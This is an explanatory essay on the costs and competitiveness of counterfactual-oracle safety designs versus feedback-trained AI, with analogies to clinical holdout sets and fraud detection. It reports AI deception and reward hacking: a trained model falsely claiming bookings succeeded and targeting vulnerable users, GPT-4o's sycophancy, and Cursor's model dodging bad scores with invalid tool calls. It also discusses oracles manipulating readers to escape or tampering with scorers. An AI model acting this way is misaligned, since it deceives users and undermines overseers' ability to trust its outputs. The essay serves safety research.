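# What counterfactual safety designs cost, and whether they can compete with feedback-trained AI systems

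## How counterfactual designs differ from feedback training, and what competitive means

Counterfactual designs are a family of proposals for keeping AI systems from doing harm. Developers score, train or penalise a system by reference to a world that differs from the actual one in a stated way, such as one where nobody reads the system's answer or one where the system had done nothing. This is meant to remove incentives to manipulate people or cause side effects, but it also makes the system somewhat less useful. Today's leading language models come from a different method, reward-based oversight, in which developers train and correct a system using scores for its actual outputs or their results. Whether counterfactual designs could compete with this method depends on the drawbacks of both.

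Suppose a system forecasts a company's profit, investors read the forecast and trade on it, and the company reports its figures three months later. A developer could reward the system for how close the forecast came to those figures. The forecast could then earn a reward either because the system analyzed the company well or because the forecast itself influenced investors and customers. The developer could instead reward accuracy only on occasions when nobody read the forecast. Influencing investors then can't increase the reward, because no investors saw the forecasts that were scored.

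### Training on feedback

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, it writes several responses to a prompt. Some procedure gives each response a numerical score, called the reward, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training in roughly this way, and adds that the rewards come from many signals, such as whether the answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.

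Feedback training relies mainly on two kinds of score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses and mark the one they prefer, developers train a second model (the reward model) on those judgements, and the reward model then scores new responses in people's place. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no answer key, so the score has to reflect how clear, complete and helpful people find the response. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and about 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

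The other kind of score comes from an outcome that a program can check. If a model is asked for the sum of all the primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final number from its response, compare it with 77 and assign a score of 1 or 0. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code against tests. Rubrics fall between the two kinds. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes them as lists of explicit criteria that another language model uses to judge a response. The results add up to one reward, which depends heavily on the judge. Developers combine these methods freely. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, was trained on checkable problems until progress levelled off, and then in a final stage that mixed in preference scores.

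All of this training strengthens whatever raises the score, which is a weakness because a response can raise its score without being better. It can do this by influencing the scorer or by changing the part of the world that the scorer will look at.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how a model can learn to influence the people who score it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to make a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to mark down responses that admitted the failure, and the trained model claimed the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting, the researchers set as few as 2 percent of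 users to approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from cues in their background and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else.

Another language model supplied the ratings, so the experiment shows how exploitable feedback affects training but not how much of it real people give. Real users gave some of this feedback in April 2025, when OpenAI added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in an update to its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused this behaviour and that user feedback had probably amplified it.

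*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) illustrates influence on the world with a stock forecast. A system predicts that a share will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the system, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the prediction earns full reward. A prediction can earn reward by fulfilling itself only if it reaches the world before it is scored, which mostly doesn't happen in ordinary feedback training. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, prompts come from a fixed dataset and the response does not shape the next prompt. For example, the primes below 20 add up to 77 whatever the model writes. For much of current training, then, the concern is with the scorers rather than with influence on the wider world, so hiding the answers from readers would be unnecessary.

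That changes once developers train on what happens after release, as the coding-tool company Cursor does. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company serves a version of its coding model to users, turns their reactions into rewards and ships a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a comparison test, the method raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28 percent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent.

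It also went wrong twice. The developers had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. At another point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The team caught both problems, and Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks, whereas a benchmark would record a higher score. That seems right for tricks that annoy users, but a trick that pleases them, like the flattery in GPT-4o, would look like success.

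### The counterfactual oracle

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions about one. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of the answers open to it would lead people to let it out of its confinement, and getting out brings the highest reward available. An oracle that maximises reward will give that answer. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads what it wrote would remove the motive, but if that were all, the oracle would also have no reason to answer well. Their counterfactual oracle keeps the shutdown and adds a reward on rare occasions when the answer stays hidden. It works like this:

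1. A person asks for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's profit in three months' time.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether this is an erasure episode. The chance that it is, the erasure probability, is small.
4. If it is not, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer.
5. If it is, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic scorer waits for the true value of F, compares it with o and pays out a reward accordingly.

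In symbols, the oracle's reward is

R' = I_E × R

where R is the score for accuracy and I_E equals 1 in an erasure episode and 0 otherwise.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) shows why this works with a causal diagram for each result of the draw. If people read the answer, it affects the world, but the reward is zero regardless. If the answer is scored instead, the reward depends on the world, but nobody has read the answer, so it can't have affected the world. In both cases, no causal path runs from the answer through the world to the reward, so the answer that would have freed the oracle now earns no reward.

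The last step is to choose R so that it rewards accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer o equals the expected value of F. The usual choice is negative squared error, −(F − o)². Suppose the company will make 4 million with probability three quarters and 8 million with probability one quarter, so that the expected profit is 5 million. Counting in millions, an answer of 5 has an expected score of −(¾ × 1 + ¼ × 9) = −3. Answers of 4 and 6 both score −4 on average, and an answer of 8 scores −12. In general, the expected squared error is the variance of F plus the square of the gap between o and the expected value of F. The oracle cannot change the variance, here 3, so it does best by closing the gap, which happens only at o = 5. Other scores also work. For any strictly convex, differentiable function g, the score g(o)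 + (F − o)g′(o) has its highest expected value when o equals the expected value of F. Choosing g(o) = o² gives negative squared error plus F², a term that a hidden answer cannot change.

The proof requires that F not depend on the answer. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that proper scoring rules have been used to elicit honest reports from human experts, then turns to the harder case of predictions that influence their own outcome. In the same example, suppose investors read the forecast, and a forecast of zero would ruin the company if they believed it. An oracle that answers zero then has a squared error of zero and scores 0, while an honest answer would score −3. The dishonest answer scores better because squared error rewards certainty, and a bankrupt company's outcome is easier to predict.

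Erasure restores the proof. In an erasure episode nobody reads the forecast, the company carries on as before, and an answer of zero has an expected score of −28 against −3 for the honest one. If the erasure probability is 1 in 100, the oracle's expected rewards are −0.28 and −0.03. The factor of 100 shrinks both numbers and leaves their order alone, so even very rare erasures are enough to make the honest answer the best one, for an oracle that already knows how to find it. (An oracle that still has to learn gets feedback only from the erasures, which is where much of the expense comes in.)

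For the scheme to work, Armstrong and O'Rourke require an automatic scorer that the oracle cannot manipulate. The oracle must also be unable to influence the random draw. The score is negative squared error, which is never above zero, so an oracle with any influence over the draw would do best to prevent erasures altogether. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model that the system plans with. Even when everything works, the answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it, which is not quite what the reader asked. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that this answer describes the wrong world, and Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the resulting error in a small simulation of company profits.

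Designs for systems that do more than answer questions rely on similar comparisons. An impact penalty reduces a system's reward for changing the world relative to a baseline, often what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Indifference designs adjust an agent's rewards or its learning so that it has nothing to gain or lose from being interrupted or corrected. The agent therefore learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it.

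Consequence-invariant training applies the idea to the whole training process. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor only on a fixed dataset and a set of prior probabilities, so that developers never select a version of it because of what its deployed outputs caused. That would forbid both Cursor's five-hour loop and choosing between two finished versions by how well they did after release. The predictor can still forecast an action's effects, as *AI Safety* (2026) points out in its summary of the proposal, but training doesn't reward it for causing them.

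### What it means to compete

A perfectly safe system can be useless. If the erasure probability is set to 1, a counterfactual oracle can't manipulate readers, but nobody ever reads its answers. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats "do nothing" as a proposal and rejects it for the same reason, since it causes no catastrophe but also changes nothing. Hubinger therefore grades each of the eleven proposals on competitiveness as well as safety. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. None of the eleven is a counterfactual oracle, but the same criteria apply to one. The question is whether developers can build it at about the cost of its rivals,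 and whether it then does what users want about as well.

A design might be cheap to train but produce a system nobody wants, or it might produce an excellent system at ten times the price. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) divides competitiveness slightly differently, into the cost of building and running a system, its performance, and the date it is ready. In a race decided by the first very capable system, a project whose system is twice as good at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late.

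Kokotajlo also shows that whether a design is competitive depends on the contest. Kokotajlo rates impact penalties as cheap and fairly quick to build. They could compete in an economy that AI systems take over gradually, but they would do badly in a struggle between great powers, where an adviser that must avoid large effects on the world would be of little use. Kokotajlo calls these ratings "mere hot takes", and they rest on no measurements, but they are a reason not to call a design competitive or uncompetitive without specifying the contest.

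Researchers call the performance or money given up to make a system safer an alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the pretrained model's score on a broad set of tests of general ability, minus the same model's score after safety training. The tax is positive if safety training reduced the model's general ability and negative if it improved it.

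The measured alignment tax depends a good deal on the choice of test and comparison. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives an example in which even the sign changes. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than the raw GPT-3 model on some standard tests of question answering and translation, which is a positive tax. But the tax was heavily negative when people compared responses to the kinds of prompt that OpenAI's customers wrote. They preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the larger model's prompt included worked examples.

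Changing the comparison system matters as much. Suppose that on a set of tasks a raw pretrained model scores 50, a counterfactual system built from it scores 70, the same system without its counterfactual part scores 72, and a commercial rival trained on human and automated feedback scores 80. The counterfactual system's tax is −20 against the raw model and 2 against the version without the counterfactual part, and its shortfall against the rival is 10. Only the 2 is the alignment tax proper, because only that comparison isolates the effect of the safety measure. A customer choosing between products cares about the 10, most of which may come from differences in data, computing power or skill.

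Even a careful study can leave the baseline unclear. Sun and colleagues start their experiments from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which their makers had already tuned to follow instructions, so the "before" models are far from raw. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an encyclopedia-style entry on a forum about AI risk, defines the tax relative to "an unaligned alternative". A feedback-trained rival doesn't fit that definition, because its developers have also paid for raters, filters and safety training, and some of that spending affects its score.

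A difference in scores also doesn't show how the loss reaches the person who bears it. Some of the loss comes from training, before anyone uses the system. Leike's essay describes two taxes of this kind: the researchers, computing time and human feedback needed to align a model, and the delay before its release. For a counterfactual oracle, this part of the loss includes every erasure episode it needs in order to learn.

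Other losses recur with every question. Leike suggests measuring these by the extra computation the safer model needs to match the other one's performance. If the safer model always has to write two responses and keep the better, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four responses on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, Leike puts the tax at 40 percent, though by the same method it should be 30, since the average task takes 1.3 responses. With a counterfactual oracle, the recurring losses also include the occasional question whose answer nobody gets to see.

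The remaining losses are tasks that become impossible, and these can't be measured in extra computation because no amount of it makes the task possible again. For example, a counterfactual oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone would test the treatment if the answer were erased. If nobody would, the scorer has no result to compare the answer with, and a larger oracle does not help. An average score can hide this kind of loss. A system that does every task 5 percent worse gets the same average as one that does 95 percent of tasks perfectly and cannot do the rest. The owner of the first system can make up the difference with more computing time, but the owner of the second needs another system for the tasks it cannot do.

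## The cost of hiding some answers in order to score them

A counterfactual oracle earns reward only in erasure episodes, when its answer is hidden and scored, so someone goes without an answer each time it learns. A forecasting service that receives 10,000 questions a day and sets the erasure probability at 1 percent would withhold an average of 100 forecasts a day and deliver the other 9,900.

Those 100 customers lose whatever a forecast would have been worth to them. Averaged over all customers, the loss is 1 percent of the value of the service.

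Erasure also affects the other 9,900 customers, though less visibly, because the oracle learns nothing from the answers they read and so improves more slowly. It collects 100 scores a day, so if it needs 50,000 to become reliable, that takes 500 days and 5 million questions. A system that learned from every answer would have 50,000 scores in five days. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, they plotted its error against the number of erasures rather than the number of questions, because it too learned only from erased answers. Raising the erasure probability to 10 percent would cut the 500 days to 50, but one customer in ten would then get no answer.

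Scores may also arrive late, since a forecast of profits in three months' time can't be scored until then. With that delay, about 9,000 hidden forecasts are awaiting a score at any moment, and the 50,000th score arrives after 590 days. A feedback-trained system that learned from the same profit figures would wait just as long, so the delay puts the oracle at a disadvantage only where its rival can learn from a rater who scores the forecast immediately.

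Finally, a customer whose answer is hidden can't ask another oracle instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out because the first oracle might foresee it, and its best answer would then be a forecast for a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong applied a similar rule in *Contest*, a 2019 competition for good questions to put to an oracle. Entrants could run the oracle only once per episode, and had to justify using several oracles on the same problem. The customer therefore gets no oracle's answer to that question until the outcome is known, and that loss may be much greater than the price of one forecast.

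### How many answers to hide

Suppose the service will receive N questions in all and erases n of them. Each erased answer costs v. The error in each answer that people do read costs k/√n, since the error in an estimated average typically shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. When n is small compared with N, the total cost is about

C(n) = vn + Nk/√n

More erasures raise the first term and lower the second. Setting the derivative, v − Nk/(2n^(3/2)), to zero gives the best number of erasures:

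n* = (Nk/2v)^(2/3)

If k and v both equal 1, an answer from an oracle that has been scored only once is worth no more than an erased answer.

| Questions (N) | Best number of erasures | Share erased | Total cost as a share of the value of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% | 18% |
| 1 million | 6,300 | 0.63% | 1.9% |
| 1 billion | 630,000 | 0.063% | 0.19% |

A thousand times as many questions call for only a hundred times as many erasures, so the share of answers erased falls as the service grows. At the best n, errors cause twice as much loss as erasures, about 12,600 against 6,300 for a million questions. The exact choice of n matters little, since halving it raises the total loss by about 11 percent and doubling it by about 14 percent.

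The formula understates the oracle's cost because it treats every served answer as if all n scores were available from the start. In a running service, the scores accumulate as answers are erased. If the erasure probability is p throughout, the oracle has about pt scores after t questions, and the total cost is roughly vpN + 2k√(N/p). With a million questions and k = v = 1, the best p is exactly 1 percent, which means 10,000 erasures and a total cost of 30,000, or 3 percent. The exponent is still 2/3, but the total cost is about 60 percent higher than the original formula gives.

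Delayed scores can do more damage than that. If the oracle answers 10,000 questions a day and each score takes 90 days to arrive, it answers the first 900,000 of a million questions before it learns anything. The figures in the table therefore apply best to services that get their scores quickly or run for years.

The same exponent appears in partial monitoring, the theory of learning when an action doesn't always reveal whether it was right. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) gives the example of a program that sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail and can request the correct label for any email, though each request adds to its loss. The program's regret is its total loss minus the loss from the best fixed choice in hindsight. Over T emails, the smallest regret that any method can guarantee grows as T^(2/3). *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with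 Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains that problems are this hard when the learner can get information only by taking an action with a large loss. An erasure is such an action, so better timing probably wouldn't improve the exponent in the worst case.

A system loses less while learning when a useful action also reveals the truth. In the apple-tasting problem, a grower either sends an apple to market or bites into it. Biting shows whether the apple is rotten, and is the right choice if it is. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) gives the achievable regret for this problem as order √T over T rounds. A system that learns from the answers it serves can do at least as well. Ignoring constants, regret over a million questions is 10,000 for the oracle and 1,000 for the system that learns from served answers. The ratio grows as N^(1/6), where N is the number of questions, and reaches about 32 at a billion.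 Regret per question still shrinks toward zero for both, so a large service could learn far less efficiently than its competitor and lose very little per question.

### Hidden predictions in hospitals

Hospitals have a version of this problem even without an oracle. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two examples. A model that flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge can prompt care that prevents the return. A forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. In both cases, the records no longer show what would have happened without the forecast, so a model that learns from them gets the risks wrong. One remedy is much the same as the oracle's, though nobody suspects the model of manipulation. The hospital withholds the score from the doctors of a random group of patients, called the holdout set, and retrains the model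 on that group.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large the group should be. They write the total cost as

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the cost of a patient whose doctor has no score, and k₂(n) is the cost of a patient whose doctor uses a score trained on n others. This is the erasure formula with the learning curve left open. If harm depends on the squared error, which often falls as 1/n, the best holdout set grows as N^(1/2) instead of N^(2/3). For the forecasting service, that would mean about 1,000 erasures in a million questions instead of 6,300. Squared error seems right where a slightly wrong forecast leads to a nearly right decision, and the gloomier formula where losses are proportional to the error.

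They also derive the exponent 2/3 in a different way. They suppose that the true risks drift over time and the hospital chooses both how often to retrain and how many patients to hold out. The lowest total cost then grows as N^(2/3). If the hospital instead keeps the old score, or retrains on patients whose doctors saw it, the cost grows at least in proportion to N. With enough patients, hiding some scores therefore has a lower total cost than hiding none, at least under their assumption that a score helps in proportion to its accuracy about untreated risk.

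Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues tried the method on a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin because of their risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Over five years and about 400,000 pregnancies, the best holdout set was 10,271 women, or 2.6 percent, with 8,172 expected cases of the disease. A second estimation method gave 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, so here too the exact size made little difference to the number of cases. The researchers had no access to the original patient data and used synthetic data resembling it, so these figures are a guide to scale, not a recommendation.

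Hold-out sets are not yet standard in medicine, according to Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, though they think such sets are generally necessary for updating clinical prediction models. They cite a randomised trial in Wales that introduced a score for emergency admissions into general practice in stages, so that some practices had it before others, but its purpose was to measure the score's effects, not to retrain it.

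### Hidden predictions in fraud detection

Online businesses are less hesitant. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes a model at the payments company Stripe that gave each payment a fraud score and blocked those above 50. A year later the company retrained the model in the same way, and it performed much worse because the first model had been blocking payments all year and nobody could tell which of them were fraudulent.

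Manapat's remedy is to let through a random 5 percent of the payments that the model would block. In an invented example, 100,000 out of a million payments score above 50, the threshold for blocking. Of these, 5,000 are let through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that the model would block, so the model flags about 80,000 fraudulent payments. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score too low to be blocked, so the model catches 89 percent of all fraud. The payments let through also get a weight of 20 when the model is retrained. Stripe allows about 60 days for cardholders to notice and dispute a charge, so this method also involves a delay.

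Letting through a flat 5 percent of the payments the model would block wastes money on ones that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommends letting through many payments just above the threshold, where the model is least sure, and perhaps one in 10,000 at a score of 100. A risk team might budget 10,000 dollars a month for deliberate fraud losses and spend most of it near the threshold. A service running a counterfactual oracle can safely vary the erasure probability with the question, but not with the answer. If the probability depended on the answer, as Stripe's depends on the model's score, the oracle could use its answers to avoid being scored.

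*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) reports that many online businesses always approve a certain percentage of transactions to get an unbiased sample, which lets through fraud they could have stopped. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes something similar for insurance claims, where investigators would usually check the most suspicious claims but occasionally check the least suspicious.

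In *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection*, Krutikov, Kiriukhin and colleagues (2024) tested such a sample at the travel company Booking.com. Their random control group was between 10 and 100 times smaller than the rest of their labelled data. A standard model trained on the control group alone scored 0.471 on average precision, which is high when a model ranks fraud above honest activity. Adding tens of millions of other cases lowered the score to 0.441, because the company's own fraud controls had influenced which cases had labels.

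The larger dataset was still useful for pretraining. Krutikov and colleagues first trained a neural network to fill in missing features across all the data, then trained it to recognise fraud using the control group. The network scored 0.491, and it matched the standard model when given only 60 to 70 percent of the control group. If its learning curve had the k/√n form, reaching the same accuracy with 35 percent fewer labels would be equivalent to cutting k by about a fifth, which would lower the minimum total cost by about 13 percent. An oracle could save in the same way by learning general knowledge from other data and reserving erasures for what it can learn only from hidden answers.

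Fraud teams have a large advantage over an oracle because they learn the outcome of every payment they approve. They therefore need a random sample only of the payments they would block.

### Erasure as the labelling of live data

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that erasure is less exotic than it may seem. Developers who run a learning system on live data often can't afford to label all of it, so they label a small random sample and train on that. Christiano calls the strict version counterfactual oversight. Any case may be selected for the sample, but only after the system has acted on it. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) quotes the reason for waiting, which is that there "can't be any noticeable difference between the training and test data" if the learner can't predict which cases will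 be selected. A system that behaves well on the labelled cases should then behave well on the others. Christiano expects that even this is more than most applications need, and that developers will usually find something cheaper that works.

Wei Dai breaks the counterfactual oracle into three familiar parts. It uses supervised learning, in which a simple program compares each answer with a label that the answer did not influence. It learns online, meaning that it keeps training and can adjust as the world changes. It selects its training episodes at random. In this account, an erasure is the selection of an episode for training.

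The restatement removes much of the strangeness, but the sample's cost depends on where the labels come from. Suppose a system sorts customer complaints and a clerk labels 1 percent of them without seeing its output. The clerk's labels still get those complaints sorted, and at 2 dollars a label the company pays 200 dollars a day for 10,000 complaints. Here v is just the clerk's wage. But no clerk can supply next quarter's profit, so a forecasting service's customer gets no answer when the system's forecast is hidden.

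Training on old data reduces the need to hide answers. Last year's profits can't have depended on an oracle that didn't exist yet, so the oracle can learn from them without hiding any answers. The service then needs erasures mainly to keep up with change. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals, where a well-fitted score would never need updating if the risks didn't change.

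Another saving is to stop hiding answers to questions that readers can't influence. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test for this. For a yes-or-no outcome, they assign predictions at random and compare what happens in the two groups. If the outcome occurs with probability α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, the number of cases needed in each group is about

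χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where χ² is 3.841 for a test at the usual 5 percent level. A difference between 30 and 50 percent needs only about 46 cases per group, but one between 50 and 51 percent needs about 19,200, and even then the test misses it roughly half the time. The forecasting service could compare hidden forecasts with published ones instead of inventing predictions. Its published group is so large that about half as many hidden cases would do, or three months of erasures.

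A clean result would be reassuring about the forecasts the service has been giving. It would be weaker evidence about what an oracle might do once its reward depended on readers' reactions, because training could then favour unusual answers with much larger effects. The test alone would therefore not justify dropping erasure.

Erasure provides less safety than simple diagrams of an oracle suggest. Wei Dai warns that an oracle could perform badly, possibly harmfully, while adjusting to a change in the world. In the discussion below the post, Alex Turner objects that a physical machine computes the score, so a capable oracle might tamper with it. Christiano answers that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't optimise for tampering, and that the danger is in the goals the trained system happens to acquire. Wei Dai ends up less confident than in the original post. Training would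 have to produce a system that minimises its error while ignoring its own influence on the outcome, which Wei Dai considers a rather unnatural kind of agent.

### Rare and high-stakes questions

Payment companies can spread the cost over millions of cases, but a government might ask an oracle only twenty questions in a decade, such as how a pandemic will spread or whether a bank's failure will bring down others. With N = 20 and k = v = 1, the best plan is to erase about five of the answers. The total cost is then 11.7, or 59 percent of the value of all twenty answers.

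High stakes alone don't change the best number of erasures, n*, which depends only on the ratio of k to v. If losing an answer does a thousand times more harm, a wrong answer probably does too, so the ratio stays the same. Chislett and colleagues expect the two harms to rise together in medicine. Higher stakes do affect whether anybody will accept the individual loss.

Chislett and colleagues think a holdout set could be defensible for SPARRA, one of their two case studies. This Scottish model estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year. Family doctors treat its score as one consideration among many, so withholding it from some patients does little immediate harm. The other case study, the Epic Sepsis Model, checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of a condition that can kill them. Chislett and colleagues think withholding its alerts would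 be a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent, even though an inaccurate model is also more dangerous there. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues put the same limit into their formula. If it is unacceptable for even one patient to lack a score, k₁ is infinite, the best holdout set is empty, and the hospital has to accept a worse model.

A developer might get around this by training the oracle on many ordinary questions and giving the rare ones just enough chance of erasure to preserve the incentive. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 0.1 percent of the answer's value. But this approach relies on the oracle's skill and honesty carrying over from ordinary questions to momentous ones. Christiano's argument doesn't show that they will, since it requires the scored cases to be a random sample of all cases. Even with a 1 percent chance of erasure, the probability that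 none of the twenty questions gets a score is 0.99^20, or 82 percent.

A long record of good scores also doesn't rule out a rare disaster. After 6,300 scored answers without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,100, at 95 percent confidence. That may be tolerable for a service that answers a million low-stakes questions, but it may not be when a country's pandemic policy depends on the answer.

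High stakes also put pressure on the people who run the system, because somebody will want to read a hidden forecast that could save thousands of lives. If the oracle predicts that they will read it, its expected score depends on how readers respond, and the safety argument fails even if no erasure ever happens. The developer therefore has to ensure, before submitting the question, that an erased answer can't be recovered.

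### Insurance, pauses and other oracles

Commenters under *Contest* suggested "erasure insurance" to compensate clients who lose their answers. This looks easy if there is a separate draw for each question. The forecasting service would have about 100 claims a day, rarely many more than 120, and the fair premium on an answer worth 500 dollars would be 5 dollars. But insurance only moves the loss to people who can afford it and doesn't reduce it, and money is poor compensation for a missed sepsis alert.

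The commenters were considering a harder problem, chains of forecasts. Suppose people ask an oracle to predict the message they would write a week later if the oracle stayed silent. If they consult another oracle during that silent week, the message can contain information from a week further ahead, and repeating this can extend the chain for years. A hostile AI system that arises at the far end of the chain, in the world where the answers stayed hidden, could then influence what people read today. The proposed solution was to stop using oracles for N days whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an erasure, and to pay for the interruption out of the insurance.

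With separate draws, the forecasting service would have 100 erasures every day, so this rule would close it on the first day and keep it closed. But Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions to share one erasure, so the service could make one draw a day for the whole batch. With a 1 percent chance of erasure each day and 90-day forecasts, it would run for 100 days on average, lose the last day's answers to the scorer, and then close for 90 days. Customers would lose 91 days of answers out of every 190. To cover that loss, the premium on each of the 99 days when customers get answers would have to be 92 percent of an answer's value.

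Forecasting only a week ahead lowers the premium to 8 percent. With 90-day forecasts, reducing the daily chance of an erasure to 1 in 10,000 brings the premium below 1 percent, but the service would then wait 27 years, on average, for its first batch of scores. Pausing after every erasure is therefore practical for an oracle that has already been trained, but close to unworkable for one that needs erasures to learn.

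Competition between firms creates a further problem, because each firm would normally decide at random, independently of the others, when to hide its forecast. Take the company from the earlier example, which has an expected profit of 5 million but would collapse if investors believed a forecast of zero. Suppose two firms run counterfactual oracles on it, each with an erasure probability of 1 percent. When the first firm's forecast is hidden, investors still see the second firm's forecast 99 percent of the time. If that forecast is zero, the first oracle's most accurate answer is only 50,000. If investors treat a figure that low as zero, the second oracle's most accurate answer is also 50,000. The two oracles can therefore settle on forecasts that ruin a healthy company, even though neither can improve its score by moving the market with its own forecast.

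The first oracle reports E(F | E₁), but its users want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome when both answers are hidden. Independent draws hide both answers only once in 10,000 questions. At 10,000 questions a day, that leaves one properly scored question a day instead of 100. A third firm would reduce that to one every 100 days.

If all the firms shared one random draw, every oracle's answer to a question would be hidden at the same time, and there would again be 100 scores a day. The firms would need a source of randomness that none of their oracles could predict or influence, and a rule for deciding when two questions are the same. That rule would be hard to write, because one firm may ask about a company's profit and another about its share price, and a published forecast of either can change both.

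## Predictions about a world in which nobody read them

A counterfactual oracle learns from erasures, the episodes in which its answer stays hidden, so it predicts what happens when nobody reads the answer. But its customers read the answer and act on it, and other people may too, so the outcome can differ from the prediction. Whether the difference harms a customer depends on the decision the customer has to make.

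The value of information measures this. It is the expected value of the best choice after learning a fact, minus the value of the best choice without it. If a is the choice, F the fact and U(a, F) the payoff, then

value of information = E[max_a U(a, F)] − max_a E[U(a, F)]

The company will make a profit of 4 million with probability three quarters and 8 million with probability one quarter. An investor can buy that profit in advance for 6 million, or decline. The expected profit is 5 million, so an investor who knows only these probabilities declines and gains nothing. An investor who knew the profit would buy only when it was 8 million, gaining 2 million a quarter of the time. The value of information is therefore half a million. This value is never negative for someone who understands the information, because they can always ignore it, but someone who misunderstands it can end up worse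 off.

The formula assumes that F is the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast, but a published forecast can change F. People's responses to a prediction can make it come true (a self-fulfilling prediction) or make it fail (a self-defeating one). *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, so the visitor watches it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, and drivers fill it. A counterfactual oracle would report E(F | erasure) in these cases, but a user who acts after the forecast is published may need E(F | the answer is read).

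### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated company profits to show the gap between these two figures. The simulation has 26 invented companies, numbered 1 to 26. Company i makes a profit of 26 − i if its forecast stays hidden, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If investors and consumers see the forecast, the profit is 70 percent of 26 − i plus 60 percent of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 and gets a forecast of 6 makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

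The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It took a company's identity as input, predicted that company's profit, and learned only from erasures, the cases in which its forecast was hidden. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

Even a perfectly trained oracle makes errors when its forecasts are published. If a company's profit in the hidden case is u, the oracle forecasts u, but the published profit is 0.7u + 0.6u = 1.3u. The forecast is too low by 0.3u, so the squared error is 0.09u². The average of u² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so the mean squared error settles near 0.09 × 212.5 = 19.1. Its square root is about 4.4, compared with an average published profit of 16.25. More erasures don't reduce this error, because the oracle already predicts the hidden case perfectly.

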